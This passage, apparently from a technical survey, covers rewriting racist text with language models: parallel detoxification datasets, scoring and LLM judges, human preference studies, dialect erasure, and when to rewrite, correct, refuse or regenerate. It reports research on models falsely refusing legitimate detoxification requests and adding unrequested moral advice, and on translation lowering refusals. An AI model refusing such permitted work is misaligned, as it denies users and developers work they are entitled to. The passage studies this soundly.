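| Remove the claim | Some drivers are less skilled. | No | No |

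An edit can't remove the racism from a racist generalisation without changing its meaning, because the racism is part of the meaning. Getting rid of the racism means removing the claim itself, since softening the wording leaves the generalisation intact and makes it harder for a classifier to detect.

Researchers often ask a model to remove prejudice from a text but keep its viewpoint. For example, a rewriting prompt in *Text Detoxification* (2025) tells the model to remove discrimination and bias while "preserving the original viewpoint and emotional tone". These instructions make sense for a rude complaint about a late train, but they contradict each other if the viewpoint is that one ethnic group drives badly.

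Rewriting racist text is easier for a chatbot than for a social network. People may object if software changes an opinion they posted, but a rewrite of a chatbot's reply can drop the racist claim. It should keep the correct information in the rest of the reply.

### Pairs of texts for training and scoring

An editing model learns from parallel data, in which each unacceptable text comes with an acceptable version of the same text. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, collected such pairs from crowd workers in three steps:

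1. A worker rewrites a toxic sentence so that it is no longer offensive but means the same, or reports that this is impossible.
2. Other workers check that the two sentences mean the same.
3. Others check that the new sentence contains no insults or swear words.

The researchers asked three workers to rewrite each of 21,000 sentences and obtained acceptable rewrites for 12,610 of them, at a cost of about $800. They excluded sentences whose content was itself offensive, such as one that called Wikipedia "nothing but a bunch of American racists".

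They then trained BART, a transformer that turns one text into another, on these pairs. Six researchers judged 76% of its rewrites of 200 sentences to be harmless, faithful and fluent, compared with 21% when swear words were just deleted. Deletion scored high on an automatic measure of similarity (0.93), but the judges thought it preserved the meaning in only 44.5% of cases. Deleting a word can leave a sentence such as "your types of examples are", which shares most of its words with the original but makes no sense.

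The TextDetox shared tasks, competitions in which teams rewrite the same texts, extended this work to other languages. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, provided 1,000 pairs for development and testing in each of nine languages. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, added 600 pairs in each of six more. The 2025 task scored each rewrite from 0 to 1 for harmlessness (TOX), similarity of meaning (SIM) and fluency (FL), then averaged the products over n texts:

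J = (1/n) × Σ (TOX × SIM × FL)

A rewrite with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 gets 0.68. The table gives the 2025 results for English, along with a second set of scores given by a language model acting as judge.

| Source of the rewrite | Automatic score | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.822 | 0.846 |
| MetaDetox, the best team in English | 0.742 | 0.893 |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 0.708 | 0.858 |
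| Deleting listed words | 0.473 | 0.453 |
| Copying the text unchanged | 0.353 | 0.370 |

The two methods give different results on whether the best system beat the human annotators. Neither is a close substitute for human judgement, and fluency scores from the general-purpose models tested as judges correlated with human ratings at less than 0.35. In the 2024 task, people determined the final ranking by comparing the offensiveness of the original and the rewrite, checking whether the meaning was similar, and rating the fluency of each.

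These competitions mostly measure how well systems remove swearing. The 2024 definition of toxicity covers vulgar language but excludes hateful insults against individuals or groups, and so excludes most racism. Annotators often couldn't find an acceptable way to rewrite even this milder material. In the Japanese data, they rewrote 600 of 3,488 sentences, and most of the others were toxic throughout. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) reports 1,103 rewrites from 3,521 toxic German sentences.

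In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built ParaDeHate, a dataset specifically for hate speech. They gave 11,905 hateful posts to GPT-4o-mini, which initially failed to rewrite 4,103 of them. A different prompt recovered 474, leaving 8,276 pairs of original and rewritten posts. The same model was supposed to discard rewrites that changed the meaning or were still toxic, but judging from these totals, it seems to have discarded none.

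A separate classifier labelled 95% of the rewrites from a BART model trained on ParaDeHate as non-toxic, compared with 65% when the researchers only deleted toxic words. But it also labelled 31% of the original hateful posts as non-toxic, so a rewrite could keep the hateful claim and still pass if the classifier does not detect the new wording. Yuan and colleagues report no human ratings of the rewrites. A developer who trains on ParaDeHate's pairs should have people read a sample first.

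### What human judges prefer

*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) compared two ways of editing harmful sentences with a small language model. In one, the model was told which words were harmful and could change only those. In the other, it could rewrite the whole sentence. Thirty-one people compared the results for 60 sentences, half from HateXplain and half written to avoid slurs and explicit attacks on protected groups.

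| Preferred version | Milder sentences | Stronger sentences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence rewritten | 26 | 13 | 39 |
| Only marked words changed | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 6 |

People who preferred the narrow edit most often said the full rewrite had changed too much, while those who preferred the full rewrite most often said the narrow edit had left too much harm. For example, removing the swear word from an insult still left "You're a waste of space". Narrow edits could also reverse the meaning, as when the model changed "a dumb comment" to "a thoughtful comment" in a sentence telling someone to think before speaking.

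Park divided the sentences into milder and stronger ones, and no one checked that division independently. The sample is also too small to show which method is better for racist text. GPT-4o also preferred full rewrites overall, but its agreement with the human majority on individual sentences was barely better than chance (kappa of about 0.07), which shows the danger of relying on automatic judges.

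Two other studies are more favourable. In *AraDetox* (2026), human judges found that GPT and Gemini models preserved the meaning of Arabic posts in 86% to 93% of cases. The GPT rewrites tended to add material, while Gemini's stayed closer to the original. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) had language models rewrite text generated from ToxiGen prompts, which concern minority groups. Only a small fraction of the results scored as toxic, but the scoring was automatic, and automatic scoring misses the kind of polite prejudice that ToxiGen's statements mostly contain.

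Even a low rate of changed meanings matters when racism is rare. In the earlier example of a million replies, the classifier wrongly flagged 9,990 harmless ones. If rewriting changed the meaning of 7% to 14% of them, as in *AraDetox*, it would distort about 700 to 1,400 good answers. The number could be lower, since harmless replies need less editing. A developer should measure the rate by running harmless replies about race through the editor. The editor's training data should also include many such replies, each paired with an unchanged copy.

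### Models that refuse to rewrite

A language model may refuse to edit a hateful text even when asked to remove the hate. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested this with nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. The study used about 47,000 English texts from Davidson's dataset, HateXplain and ParaDetox, and a single instruction, "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning."

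Another language model, Phi-4, labeled which outputs were refusals and also counted rewrites that came with unnecessary moral advice. On a sample of 200 outputs, its labels matched the consensus of two human annotators 87% of the time.

Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 16.9% on Davidson's tweets and from 3.7% to 20.1% on ParaDetox. They were highest on HateXplain, where Mixtral refused 32.5% of the texts. HateXplain contains more names of social groups, which may explain the difference. Swearing seems to have mattered less, since only about 20% of the refused HateXplain texts contained a swear word.

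Im and colleagues divided each target category's share of the refused texts by its share of all the texts. A ratio above 1 means that the models refused texts in that category disproportionately often.

| Category mentioned in the text | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Social class, culture, sexual orientation, race and ethnicity | 1.16 to 1.30 |
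| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

The ratio for race and ethnicity was 1.32 for Gemma 2 but 0.86 for Gemma 3. The figures for nationality and religion also matter to a developer concerned with racism, because racist remarks often refer to Pakistanis or Muslims rather than to a race.

The researchers also tested five of the models in other languages. Refusals were most common in Spanish, where Gemma 2 refused more than 40% of the texts, and rarest in Chinese, where GPT-4o mini refused 0.44%. In German, texts about race and ethnicity were the most overrepresented among the refusals, whereas political ideology stood out in most other languages. The texts came from different datasets, so language may not be the only cause of these differences.

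Because the refusal rate was low in Chinese, the researchers translated HateXplain's English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translated the results back. Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%, or from roughly 1,400 to 130 on a set of about 12,000 posts.

Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean better rewrites. Im and colleagues suggest that models refuse less in Chinese because they are worse at recognising harmful Chinese text. They report toxicity scores only for the posts that the model still refused, so the scores do not show whether the rewrites removed the hate. Their one measure of the rewrites found some overlap in meaning with the originals. Translation can also lose the local sense of an insult. A developer would need people to read the rewrites before adopting this method.

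All nine models are now old, and newer ones may refuse less often. Refusals are still worth testing for, because an editing system could count "I can't help with that" as a successful rewrite. The sentence is fluent and harmless, so a toxicity classifier would pass it.

### Rewriting dialect into standard English

Editing can also remove a writer's dialect. Logacheva and colleagues found that their workers, without being asked, often replaced colloquial phrases with more formal ones and corrected spelling and punctuation. Some also replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. A model trained on these pairs could learn to treat standard English as part of being polite and to avoid the word "murder" even in a history of lynching.

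Fluency scoring can reinforce the tendency to rewrite dialect into standard English. *ParaDetox* measures fluency with a classifier trained on judgements of grammatical acceptability, which may favour "I am so happy" over "I be so happy". Many toxicity classifiers also have a dialect bias, so a system that combines the two could flag a user's poem in African American English and then return it in standard English.

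For the Tatar part of the 2025 TextDetox data, the organisers told annotators to preserve the writer's spelling, including the choice between Russian and Tatar letters. A developer could help preserve dialect by giving similar instructions and having speakers of African American English check the results.

### When to rewrite, correct, refuse or start again

Rewriting is best suited to a mostly sound reply that contains one racist remark. If an accurate answer about immigration includes a joke about Mexicans, the system can delete the joke and keep the rest. Human ratings of BART's rewrites show that editing can work well when the offensive part can be separated from the rest of the content. Rewriting also suits requests to make an angry message polite, because the user's viewpoint matters in that case.

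A new answer is better than a rewrite when the whole reply depends on a stereotype. If a user asks for career advice and the chatbot recommends jobs based on ethnicity, softer wording will not fix the advice. The many sentences that annotators could not rewrite support this, as do Welbl and colleagues' experiments, in which sampling again made toxic continuations much rarer. The system should generate the new answer from the user's question without showing the model the rejected reply, which might influence it.

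When the user has stated a racist claim or asked whether it is true, the chatbot needs to explain why it is false, because deleting its agreement would leave the claim unanswered. A correction is also the only useful response if the user has already seen the racist reply. The rewriting experiments do not test this argument for correcting, or show whether a correction would change anyone's mind. The developer also has to make sure that the screen lets corrections through, since even current models sometimes flag rebuttals that quote hate.

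Refusal is appropriate when the user wants the racism itself, such as an insulting joke about an ethnic group, and no acceptable version would satisfy the request. Changing the subject made Xu, Ju and colleagues' chatbot much safer in hostile conversations, but readers found it less engaging when it did so at any mention of a sensitive topic. Whether to refuse should therefore depend on what the user asks for, and a refusal can still offer something useful, such as a joke that doesn't rely on ethnicity.
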